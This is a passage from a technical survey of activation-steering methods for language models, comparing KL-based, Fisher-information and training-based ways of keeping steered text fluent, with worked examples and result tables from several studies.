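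The improvement in perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-2 Large both computed the perplexity and supplied the reference for the penalty. No human raters judged fluency. Ajwani and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 0.5 and got the best results at 0.15, but the on/off test doesn't show how quickly control declines at higher weights.

In a different kind of prompt optimization, a heavier fluency penalty hinders the search. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B. To a standard search that swaps one token at a time, they added a penalty on the text's average cross-entropy under the model, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Heavier weights led to texts with lower activations. At a weight of 1, three raters found the texts no easier to interpret than those from a search without the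 penalty. A plausible reason is that the search has to pass through unnatural texts to reach a good one, and a heavy penalty prevents this. Their own method, *ADAPT*, therefore applies most of its penalty late in the search. It found texts that were more interpretable and activated the feature more strongly than those from the standard search, but the late penalty may not be the reason, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The penalty measures how likely the text is, without reference to an unsteered output, so the result is only loosely comparable with PPLM.

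### Why the penalty is weak inside a loop

Both of PPLM's safeguards rely on the unsteered distribution q, which PPLM computes from all the text so far, including any repeated words. Once the text starts looping, q therefore also favours more repetition.

Suppose that "experiment" first appears where the unsteered model gives it a probability of 0.001 and the steered model gives it 0.5. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the KL divergence is 2.76. Suppose that after several repetitions the unsteered probability is 0.9 and the steered one is 0.99. The divergence is then only 0.07, so the penalty for another repetition is almost 40 times smaller than for the first appearance. Mixing also has little effect by this point. With w = 0.9, it lowers the first steered probability from 0.5 to 0.33, but the second only from 0.99 to 0.987.

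The penalty can even discourage leaving the loop. If a change to the hidden states lowered the steered probability of "experiment" to 0.1 while the unsteered probability was still 0.9, the divergence would be 1.76, about 25 times the divergence for staying in the loop.

This argument is inferred from how the program computes the penalty, and its probabilities are invented. The experiments above support its premise, since repetition makes unsteered models assign higher probability to further repetition, but they didn't measure the divergence inside a steered loop. PPLM's repetitive loops at large step sizes are consistent with the argument, but they might occur even if it were wrong, because a KL weight of 0.01 might be too small to prevent them.

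A larger KL weight would mainly affect the first few repetitions, before q has adapted. But the word that starts a loop is often one that the attribute loss rewards, such as "experiment" for science. A penalty strong enough to block the word at that point would probably also suppress its ordinary uses, which would remove some of the control over the attribute.

Ajwani and colleagues instead compute the reference by letting the model continue the input without the soft prompt, then compare this output with the steered one position by position. A loop in the steered text can't affect this reference. But the two texts soon differ in wording, so the term also penalizes a good sentence whose noun comes one word later than in the unsteered text. PPLM's repetition filter avoids both problems because it counts repeated words in the finished text and needs no reference distribution. However, it can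 only discard a loop after the model has written it.

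## Training the model on steered states: KL-then-steer and conditional pretraining

The KL penalty in PPLM constrains the intervention without changing the language model. Another approach trains the model to stay fluent when an unmodified steering vector is applied. If off-distribution activations cause the loss of fluency, this training should reduce it, so the results also test that explanation.

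### The KL-then-steer loss

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, proposed a method of this kind called KL-then-steer. It uses two copies of Llama 2 7B Chat. The teacher keeps its original weights and runs without steering. The student runs with a steering vector v added to its activations, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

loss(θ) = average over v and x of KL( p_θ(· | x, v) ‖ p₀(· | x) )

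Here x is text from ordinary conversations, p_θ is the steered student's next-token distribution, and p₀ is the unsteered teacher's.

PPLM uses the same divergence, but its optimizer can lower that divergence only by changing the intervention. A penalty on the length of αv has the same limitation. In the earlier two-token example, halving the push lowers the divergence from 0.51 to 0.09 but also lowers the probability of "carrot" from 0.5 to 0.25. KL-then-steer keeps the full push and changes the model's weights until the push no longer disturbs the output.

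Fully minimising this loss would make steering useless. The loss contains no term for the concept, so it is lowest when v has no effect on the student and "carrot" goes back to 0.1. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, the training should weaken steering for any behaviour. They rely on the difference between the ordinary requests they train on and the harmful ones on which they want the vector to work.

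For each batch, the program picks a concept such as crime or anger and computes the difference between the model's mean activations on a few sentences about it and on sentences about harmless subjects such as tennis. It multiplies this vector by a random strength between −c and c. About one batch in eight has no steering, to preserve the model's unsteered behaviour. Training changed only a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter) and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor for 200,000 conversations. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's written answers worked less well than training it to match the teacher's probabilities. A reinforcement-learning variant gave similar results but took about ten times as long.

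The conversations in the training data are already written, so the student learns to predict the next token only after clean text, never after a wrong word it generated itself. The method can therefore make the first misplaced "carrot" less likely, but it doesn't directly train the student to get out of a loop.

### How much quality the training restores

Stickland and colleagues steered both models toward caution about harmful requests. They measured the side effects with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. They also measured how often the models still gave harmful answers, once on a mixed set of requests and once under a stronger attack. (The paper prints the strengths with a minus sign.)

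| Strength | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, trained | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, trained | Stronger attack, original | Stronger attack, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 20.3% | 20.4% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 19.3% | 17.7% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 74% | 74% |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the original model's score drops by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20, so the training removes nearly 60% of the drop. At 0.75, the scores drop by 1.86 and 1.46 points, and the training removes only about a fifth. The researchers roughly equate losing one point with halving the pretraining compute, so the trained model's drop at 0.75 is still equivalent to more than one halving.

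Steering still has its intended effect at the higher strength, where both models give harmful answers equally often. At 0.5, which model responds better to steering depends on the test, but the two-point gap under the stronger attack is a difference of only one answer in 50 requests.

It is less clear that the training restores *fluency*. MT-Bench grades how good and helpful an answer is, so a model that refuses a harmless question scores poorly even if its reply is grammatical. When the researchers in the same study used a system prompt to make the original model suspicious, its score fell to 3.54, and they found that it was refusing too many harmless requests. A vector that promotes caution could cause the same refusals, and training on ordinary requests would reduce them. Some of the recovered points may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than better fluency.

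For this goal, ordinary fine-tuning did better than steering. A model fine-tuned on pairs of good and bad answers gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without steering, with an MT-Bench score of 6.43. The model trained with KL-then-steer had the same score at a steering strength of 0.5 but gave harmful answers 17.7% of the time. The paper's headline result, a 44% reduction in successful attacks, comes from combining fine-tuning with KL-then-steer. In the main table, this combination lowers the rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of a third, while fine-tuning plus steering reaches 13.4% without KL-then-steer. KL-then-steer adds 0.13 points on MT-Bench there. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful on top of fine-tuning but doesn't replace it. Steering is more flexible, since anyone can swap the vector or change its strength without retraining the model.

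### Giving the intended effect its own term

KL-then-steer, introduced in 2024, is limited by its reliance on a difference between prompts. Someone who steers a model to mention carrots wants it to do so in answers to ordinary requests, but the training teaches the student to answer those requests as if it had not been steered.

A later method adds the missing term. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, replace one feed-forward component at the steering layer with a new one, a transcoder, which does the same job through a larger number of rarely active features. They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector u on three terms of equal weight:

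loss = target loss (steered) + KL on protected prompts (steered) + KL on all prompts (unsteered)

The first term rewards the intended behaviour, so a transcoder that cancelled u would no longer have the lowest loss. After training, the researchers discard u, freeze the transcoder and fit new vectors with existing methods.

They tested one target behaviour, a preference for accepting correction, and measured one side effect, how often the steered model complied with harmful requests. The table gives their results for difference-of-means vectors on safety datasets they hadn't used in training. "Gain" is how many percentage points steering adds to the preference, compared with the same model unsteered.

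| Model | Gain, original | Gain, with transcoder | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, with transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.2 | 1.0 | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 3.0 | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3 | 5.9 | 32.8% | 12.3% |

The transcoder greatly reduces the side effect of steering, but it also greatly reduces the gain. Yu and colleagues report that the target behaviour is well preserved, and the final preference scores are similar or higher. However, the transcoder raises the preference by 1.4 to 5.0 points before any steering, and the vector then adds less than it does in the original model. Weaker steering may therefore explain part of the reduction in the side effect. It doesn't explain all of it, because another kind of vector, optimized for the target alone, lowered the preference by 2.6 points in the original Llama model but raised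 it by 5.5 with the transcoder. Yu and colleagues used a single strength, α = 2, and didn't measure fluency, so the study doesn't show whether the transcoder delays collapse.

It is also possible to keep the model and change the reference. *DIAL* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and trains a small add-on that steers it. The reference is a blend of two unsteered distributions, one computed with an instruction in the prompt and one without:

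p_ref ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

This is PPLM's mixing formula, except that α can exceed 1 and push the output beyond what the instruction alone would produce. If the instruction is to write about carrots, the reference also writes about carrots, so the loss doesn't penalize the change of subject. The reference limits how strong the control can be, because its text becomes less coherent when α exceeds 2. The researchers trained the add-on only with α between 0.5 and 2, so it has no fluent examples of stronger control to learn from.

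### Building the control into pretraining

All these methods start from a finished model. *Steerable by Design* instead trains a model, MANCELLE-3B, from scratch to write text that matches a list of concepts.

The model has an encoder that reads the list and a decoder that writes the text while attending to the encoder's output. The text can't change what the encoder computes. To make the training data, the researchers cut documents into short segments and ran each one through Gemma 3 4B and a sparse autoencoder to find the features present in it. They grouped the usable features into 844 units. For every segment, the encoder receives some units that are present and usually some that are absent.

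The list therefore gives away part of the text that the decoder is about to predict. If C is the earlier text, Y the next segment and F the list, a model that ignores the list can't bring its average loss on the segment below the entropy H(Y | C). A model that uses it can get down to H(Y | C, F). The difference is the mutual information

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

For example, if the earlier text leaves two topics equally likely and the list only identifies the right one, the list lowers the loss on the segment by ln 2, or about 0.69. Training thus rewards the decoder for relying on the list. To strengthen this reliance, the researchers joined unrelated segments at 15% of the boundaries, where the earlier text doesn't help predict the next segment. In a comparison of smaller models, this splicing raised the concept score at full strength by 12.2% with no change in fluency.

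Without steering, MANCELLE-3B predicts its own list for each new segment. Steering blends this prediction with a list for the target concept. The researchers compute the target list from examples or from a one-sentence description. A factor controls the blend, from 0 (only the model's prediction) to 6 (only the target list).

The table compares this with a difference-of-means vector on Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following. The researchers kept the 100 test concepts out of MANCELLE-3B's training.

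| Method | Factor | Concept score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, concept list | 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| | 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| | 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| | 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B, steering vector | 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| | 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 |

When the steering factor increases from 3 to 6, MANCELLE-3B's concept score rises by 0.94 and its combined score falls by 0.11. With the steering vector on Pythia, increasing the factor from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the concept score by 0.32 and lowers the combined score by 0.76.

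In one sample at full strength, with loans and mortgages as the concept, the model is asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and answers that it commands "high liquidity premiums in international real estate marketplaces". The sentences are grammatical and still about the price of beef, but they make no sense as an explanation. This failure is milder than a loop, and a judge of fluency would mostly miss it.

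### What the comparison can't settle

The off-distribution explanation predicts these results. MANCELLE-3B received a concept list with every training segment, so such a list is a normal input for it, whereas Pythia was not trained on activations with a vector added. But the two rows of results also differ in several other ways.

The factors measure different things. MANCELLE-3B's scale stops at 6, where the whole list has been replaced, but a steering vector can be lengthened indefinitely. At both its mildest and strongest settings, MANCELLE-3B receives the kind of input it was trained on, so the sweep never reaches the range where ordinary steering fails. It is fairer to compare combined scores at the same concept score, and MANCELLE-3B wins that comparison easily.

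The training data differ too. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned MANCELLE-3B on 361,018 conversations whose answers GPT-4.1 mini had written around a chosen concept. The version of Pythia in the table was not trained on these conversations. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on them, with the concept named in the prompt, it reached a concept score of 1.61 and a combined score of 1.35. Both are better than MANCELLE-3B's best, without any conditional pretraining or change to the activations. The researchers note that this comparison favours Pythia, whose instructions had the same form in training and testing. Even so, fine-tuning on good examples evidently provides much of the benefit. Conditional pretraining has a clearer advantage when someone adds text to the prompt to suppress the concept. Against the strongest such attack that both models faced, MANCELLE-3B kept 81% of its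 concept score, while the fine-tuned Pythia kept about a third.

A smaller experiment removed most of the differences between models by training a 412-million-parameter version of MANCELLE and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model on the same data, including the steered conversations. Steering the small MANCELLE with the concept list gave a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency of 0.85. A difference-of-means vector on the ordinary model reached a similar concept score, 1.43, but its fluency was only 0.05. So the gap isn't due to Pythia. The two models still differ in both training and steering method, because one has a trained control channel and the other has a vector added to its residual stream. The channel also lowered scores on a set of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, where the small MANCELLE averaged 0.15 and the ordinary model 0.22.

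KL-then-steer gives better evidence about the cause, even though its gains are smaller, because it compares the same model under the same vectors before and after training on steered states. The student and teacher start out identical, so their divergence is zero without steering, and training on unsteered text alone would have changed nothing. The improvement must therefore come from the steered batches. It is unclear how the student improved. It may have learned to process unusual activations properly, or to subtract the vector when the request is harmless. Only the first would make strong control possible on ordinary prompts.

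### Vectors and strengths outside the training

Stickland and colleagues also steered their trained model with vectors against sycophancy, which here means choosing whichever answer the user suggests. The training had included no such vectors. Steering at a strength of 1.5 reduced how often the original model chose the suggested answer from 71% to 28%, and how often the trained model did from 68% to 22%, so the trained model had evidently not learned to cancel every vector. At that strength, accuracy was 33% for the original model and 39% for the trained model.

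The protection of general quality transferred less well. On MT-Bench, steering at a strength of 1.5 lowered the original model's score from 6.53 to 6.13 and the trained model's from 6.63 to 6.24. These drops of 0.40 and 0.39 are nearly equal, so the trained model's higher score under steering comes almost entirely from its higher starting point. At a strength of 1, the drops were 0.08 and 0.02, a difference too small to mean much on 80 questions.

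Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) provide better evidence of transfer, though their experiment had a different purpose. In *Steering Awareness*, they fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations, and which concept it represented. They trained on 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16, adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt. They then steered the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, using new vectors and strengths up to 32.

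At a steering strength of 32, twice the highest used in training, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent. Averaged over strengths from 4 to 32, the trained version also gave the targeted wrong answer more often, in 34.8% of trials against 21.2% for the original. This disappointed the researchers, who had hoped that a model able to detect steering would resist it, but it is encouraging for someone who wants strong control of fluent text.

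The result is limited because a vector at one token disturbs the model much less than one at every token, and short factual answers leave little room for a loop to develop. The comparison is with the original model, so other effects of the fine-tuning may have contributed. The training can also do serious damage. The Qwen models lost less than Gemma 2 9B, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and whose score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

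Direction may matter more than strength. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected vectors of equal length from other extraction methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. Detection was at least 64% for methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the difference of means, and at most 9% for those below 0.3. Fonseca Rivera and Africa didn't report fluency by direction, so it is unknown whether the tolerance for strong steering is also limited to similar directions.

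MANCELLE-3B handles new concepts well when they arrive through the encoder as new combinations of familiar units, but it has no such tolerance for vectors applied directly to its residual stream. In the subtraction tests mentioned earlier, its fluency broke down much as it did in the ordinary models.

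## A penalty weighted by effect on token probabilities: Minimally Invasive Steering

KL-then-steer changes the model so that a given push does less damage. Minimally Invasive Steering, which Entesari and colleagues published in September 2026, instead adjusts the push, as PPLM does. It replaces PPLM's KL term with an approximation called the Fisher penalty, whose gradient has a simple formula.

The method adds a vector u to the final activation h, just before the model multiplies it by its output matrix W, so the steered logits are W(h + u). Each position in the response has its own u. No later layer or normalization processes h + u, so neither can cause a loss of fluency here. The vectors also never enter the stored keys and values, so steering one position affects later positions only through the token the model writes.

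### Reward minus divergence

An external evaluator gives each finished response a reward R. The starting point is to maximize

average R − λ · KL(steered ‖ unsteered)

where the KL divergence compares the probabilities of whole responses. If an optimizer could choose any distribution over responses, the best one would be

steered probability ∝ unsteered probability · exp(R/λ)

With λ = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e, or about 2.7. If a garbled response is e⁵⁰ times less likely than a fluent one under the unsteered model, it needs 50 more points of reward than the fluent one to become equally likely. In theory, a KL penalty therefore protects fluency unless the evaluator gives nonsense an enormous reward or the nonsense is already fairly likely under the unsteered model.

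Steering can only approximate this ideal. For example, the vector for position 40 is the same whatever the first 39 tokens are.

### Why the divergence of a whole response is hard to differentiate

The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the contexts that the steered model writes. Changing the vector at one position therefore changes both the divergence at that position and the contexts that come later.

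Suppose a response has two tokens and the first is "carrot" with probability p or "bread" with probability 1 − p. Let the divergence at the second position be 2 after "carrot" and 0.1 after "bread". The total is then

KL at the first position + 2p + 0.1(1 − p)

Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the last two terms from 1.05 to 0.86, even though the vector at the second position stays the same. A correct gradient for the first vector has to include this effect.

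A response of several hundred tokens has far too many possible contexts to sum over, so a program has to estimate the effect from sampled responses, by checking whether a given token tends to precede larger divergences. But those later divergences also depend on hundreds of other random choices, so an estimate from a few responses is very noisy.

The same difficulty arises when reinforcement learning trains language models with a KL penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that some implementations ignore the sequential effect and compute only part of the gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy estimator that uses the exact divergence at each position instead of only the sampled token.

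Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient splits exactly into a direct part, which has a formula, and a part that captures the effect on later contexts. They drop the second part. This does little harm when all the pushes are small, because the later divergences are roughly proportional to the squares of the pushes, while the direct part is proportional to the push itself.

### From the divergence to a variance

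Let q be the unsteered distribution in some context, and let δ = Wu be the list of changes that steering makes to the logits. As before, multiplying each token's probability by exp(δ(i)) and rescaling gives the steered distribution p.

To derive the penalty, imagine applying only a fraction s of the push and increasing s from 0 to 1. The divergence grows at the rate s · Varₛ(δ), where Varₛ(δ) is the variance of the logit changes when tokens have their partly steered probabilities. Adding up the growth gives an exact formula:

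KL(p ‖ q) = ∫₀¹ s · Varₛ(δ) ds

A small push hardly changes the probabilities, so the variance stays close to its unsteered value, Var_q(δ). The integral of s from 0 to 1 is ½, which leaves

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ · Var_q(δ) = ½ · uᵀFu

F = Wᵀ(diag(q) − qqᵀ)W

Here diag(q) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the Fisher information matrix, which gives the penalty its name.

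Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on a variance, so such a push costs nothing. This is correct, because softmax ignores it too. A penalty on the vector's length, ½‖u‖², treats it as the most expensive kind of change. Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that u changes their logits directly. The table gives both penalties for raising some of the logits by 1:

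| Logits raised by 1 | Length penalty | Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| The third | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0 |

In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, adding a vector αv changes the logits by α times the log-odds M, plus a constant. The Fisher penalty then becomes ½ · Var(M) · α², which has the same form as the earlier law for the rise in cross-entropy under weak steering.

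For small pushes, the approximation is accurate in real models, even when the push passes through many later layers. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted and measured divergences for 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

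### What happens when the push is large

If we raise only the third logit, by δ, the Fisher penalty is ½ · 0.1 · 0.9 · δ², or 0.045δ². The last two columns give the slopes, or how fast each quantity rises as δ increases, because an optimizer follows slopes.

| δ | Probability of the third token | Fisher penalty | True KL | Slope of the Fisher penalty | Slope of the true KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
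| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 2.88 | 2.28 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The Fisher penalty is too low up to about δ = 7 and too high beyond that because it uses a fixed variance of 0.09. In the exact formula, the variance for a push of 1 is p(1 − p), where p is the third token's probability. This variance starts at 0.09, rises to 0.25 when p reaches one half, and then falls toward zero as p approaches 1.

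The true KL can't exceed ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, because steering here can at most make the third token certain. Once the token is nearly certain, the KL barely changes if the push gets stronger or slightly weaker. At δ = 8 the Fisher penalty pulls the logit back about 30 times as hard as the true KL does. Its inaccuracy may therefore be an advantage under strong steering.

Whether the KL divergence levels off depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(unsteered ‖ steered) reaches 4.90 at δ = 8 and keeps rising by about 0.9 for each further unit of δ, because the steered model gives less and less probability to the tokens the unsteered model would write. PPLM, KL-then-steer and Entesari and colleagues all use KL(steered ‖ unsteered), which levels off.

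More seriously, the Fisher penalty can greatly underestimate the effect of steering toward tokens that are very unlikely under the unsteered model. In the earlier example, the sentence requires "of", and "carrot" has a probability of one in a million. Steering at α = 4 raises the logit of "carrot" by 12.9 and its probability to 0.28. The true divergence is 3.29, but the Fisher penalty is 0.00008, about 40,000 times too low. The penalty weights each logit change by the token's unsteered probability, so it stays small even when steering pushes the model toward a word that would break the sentence. A length penalty would at least grow with the size of the push.

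This is probably less extreme in a real model. A vector with a few thousand entries can't change just one of a hundred thousand logits, so a push toward "carrot" usually also changes the logits of plausible tokens, and the penalty counts those changes. The way the method searches for its vectors should also help.

### How the search works

In each round, the program compares the reward for each response with the average for the others and adjusts the vectors to make the tokens in the better responses more likely. At the same time, it moves each vector in proportion to −λFu, the negative gradient of the Fisher penalty.

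The program estimates F at each position from the unsteered responses in the first round and reuses it throughout the search. To multiply F by a vector u without building the matrix, it computes v = Wu, subtracts the average of v under q from every entry, multiplies each entry by its token's probability, and multiplies the result by Wᵀ. None of this requires backpropagation through the transformer.

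The rewards act only on tokens the model has sampled, so they will rarely begin to raise the probability of a word that starts at one in a million. PPLM's attribute loss lacks this safeguard because it raises every word on its list, whether or not the model would write it. The Fisher penalty might therefore protect fluency less well if combined with PPLM's loss.

Entesari and colleagues prove a bound on how far the penalty's gradient can be from the full KL's. The bound covers all three shortcuts, which are treating the variance as constant, using contexts from the unsteered model, and ignoring the effect on later contexts. As the vectors get shorter, the bound shrinks with the square of their length, while the gradient shrinks only in proportion to their length. But the bound also contains the square root of the vocabulary size, which is above 300 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and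 it adds up the pushes at the other positions. They state that the bound gives no guarantee for large interventions and doesn't limit how errors accumulate over many rounds.

### Results on four models

The main test used 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and a small reward model scored the responses. A second test used 120 programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed. Responses could have up to 512 tokens. The two smaller models generated 256 responses per prompt, in 16 rounds of 16, and the two larger ones generated 1,024, in 32 rounds of 32.

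Minimally Invasive Steering was compared with two other methods. Best-of-N draws the same number of responses from the unsteered model and keeps the one with the highest reward. AISP, from *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), also adds vectors just before the output matrix, but it tries random vectors and moves their average toward those that earned high rewards. Each score is for the best response found at any point in the search.

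| Model | SHP reward: Best-of-N | AISP | Minimally Invasive | MBPP+ tests passed: Best-of-N | AISP (better of two settings) | Minimally Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

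Entesari and colleagues report the highest average in six of the seven settings, though one of the six is a tie because Best-of-N passes the same share of tests on Llama 3 8B. The gains on code are small, since 3.6 percentage points on 120 problems is about four problems.

Although both methods generated the same number of responses, Minimally Invasive Steering took 49 seconds per prompt on LFM2.5, compared with 24 for Best-of-N, and used almost three times the peak memory. In 49 seconds, Best-of-N could have drawn about twice as many responses.

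These tests provide little evidence about fluency. The researchers measured repetition within each response and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, which they call coherence. Both stayed close to the values for Best-of-N. But the researchers measured only the highest-scoring response out of hundreds, and a reward model that gives gibberish low scores would have filtered out collapsed responses. Nobody rated how natural the responses sounded.

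The average reward within each round better indicates what a typical steered response was like. On LFM2.5, this average kept rising under Minimally Invasive Steering but fell in later rounds under AISP. The researchers consider the decline consistent with oversteering but don't claim to have identified its cause.

On SHP, the reward model that guided the search also supplied the main score, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the reward model's flaws. The goal of producing preferred answers was also unusually easy to combine with fluent writing, because a preferred answer is usually well written and on topic, unlike a text about carrots in reply to an unrelated question.

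### The penalties compared on one model

To compare penalties, Entesari and colleagues ran several versions of the search on 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5 1.2B. They measured how far each final set of vectors moved the next-token distributions, summing the divergences over responses the unsteered model wrote.

| Method | Reward | Length of the vectors | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
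| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, while the reward went up slightly. The vectors became only 28% shorter. If the divergence were proportional to the square of the length, shortening alone would have cut it by about 49%, so the penalty probably also turned the vectors toward directions with less effect on the output. Length is a poor guide to divergence, since AISP's vectors were more than five times as long as the unpenalized ones but produced less than twice the divergence.

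The direct KL penalty gave a lower reward and more than twice the measured KL of the Fisher penalty, even though the Fisher penalty is only an approximation of it. One possible reason is noise in the gradient. Another is that the true KL levels off, as described above, so it does little to shrink the vector once steering has made a token almost certain. The vectors were nearly the same length with the direct KL penalty as with no penalty, which is consistent with the second explanation.

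A separate run on 500 prompts gives some support to the second explanation. It included a version of the Fisher penalty that recomputes F from the steered probabilities in every round. This version follows the direct part of the KL gradient more closely, so it also weakens when a token becomes certain. The reward fell as the penalty came closer to the true KL: 9.26 with the fixed F, 9.06 with an intermediate version that recomputed the contexts but kept the unsteered probabilities, 8.92 with the fully recomputed F, and 8.35 with the direct KL penalty. However, the run used only one random seed, and recomputing F from a few responses could also add noise.

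With the length penalty, the measured KL was only 0.92 over a whole response, so the model was practically unsteered. Its best response out of 256 should have scored about as well as the best of 256 unsteered ones, but it scored half a point less. That gap must come from chance or some other feature of the set-up, which is a reason for caution about the 0.29-point difference between the Fisher penalty and no penalty. Rewards also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.4 for the Fisher penalty.

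The length penalty may have been weighted too heavily, and a smaller weight might have given a good compromise between reward and KL. In the three-token example, the length penalty for raising the third logit by 1 is 0.5, about 11 times the Fisher penalty for the same change. A weight that suits one penalty can therefore stop nearly all steering under the other. The researchers tested only one configuration of each penalty, so their results give one point per penalty rather than a curve of reward against KL.

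The measured KL is also an imperfect indicator of fluency. It was computed on contexts from the unsteered model, so a loop in the steered text couldn't make the divergence look small, but it also doesn't capture what happens after the steered model writes its first odd word. On the full set of 500 prompts, AISP's winning responses were no more repetitive than those of Best-of-N and almost as close in meaning to the prompt, although AISP's divergence was the largest of all. Either those two measures fail to detect the damage, or selecting the winning responses removed it, or much of the divergence was harmless.

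Best-of-N is a demanding baseline. Drawing 256 responses and keeping one makes any response at most 256 times as likely, so the KL divergence is at most ln 256, or about 5.5. Steering with the Fisher penalty scored 0.71 reward points higher than Best-of-N, before any selection among the steered responses, at a measured divergence of 47.5. The two divergences aren't strictly comparable, because one uses unsteered contexts. Still, the unsteered model wrote every response that Best-of-N returns.

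### Comparisons at equal control

A fairer test of the Fisher penalty would compare side effects at the same level of control. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this at earlier layers, where researchers usually steer. It carries the penalty back to such a layer using the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a small push u there changes the final activation. The penalty becomes ½ · uᵀGu, with G = JᵀFJ.

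They then look for the cheapest push that achieves a required change ρ in the concept. If g is the direction in which the concept score rises fastest, the requirement is g·u = ρ and the solution is

u = ρ · G⁻¹g / (gᵀG⁻¹g)

Replacing G with the identity matrix gives the shortest vector that does the job, which is what a length penalty favours.

The experiments changed the form of a verb, such as from "run" to "runs", until the new form reached a chosen share of the probability. Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence only over tokens outside the concept, so the intended change didn't count as damage. The Fisher version reduced this divergence, compared with the same procedure without G, by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama 3 8B and 2.45 on Qwen3 8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those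 models, the advantage was no longer significant.

The Fisher direction can remain useful even when the formula no longer gives the right divergence. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues found that it was almost identical to the direction with the smallest actual divergence, even though the pushes were typically at least 82 times the size for which they could guarantee the approximation. The required concept change was small, though, so this is better evidence that the guarantee is cautious than that the direction works for strong steering. In real models, the Fisher direction's advantage over the ordinary gradient falls further below its predicted value as the steps get larger. Picozzi tested three increasing step sizes and measured 92%, 86% and then 76% of the predicted advantage.

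Picozzi also compared the Fisher approach with an explicit KL penalty for fine-tuning a model with 70 million parameters. Over three levels of control, the tuned KL penalty caused 1.57 times as much unwanted change as the Fisher approach. This result agrees with Entesari and colleagues' ranking and covers several levels of control instead of one. But the model was tiny, and the experiment changed its weights, not its activations.

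Picozzi's study of earlier layers found that the Fisher penalty's advantage over ordinary directions shrinks toward the output. The results for the two larger models in *FishBack* are consistent with this, although on GPT-2 Small the advantage lasted to the final layers. Minimally Invasive Steering acts at the very end of the model, so its benefit over a well-tuned length penalty might be smaller than the single-configuration comparison suggests.

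The verb experiments also did not test the case where the penalty is weakest. Wang and colleagues chose contexts where the three most likely next tokens were all verbs from their test pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. Switching from "run" to "runs" there is a much smaller change than writing "carrot" where the sentence needs "of".

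## Correcting or limiting the intervention instead of penalizing it

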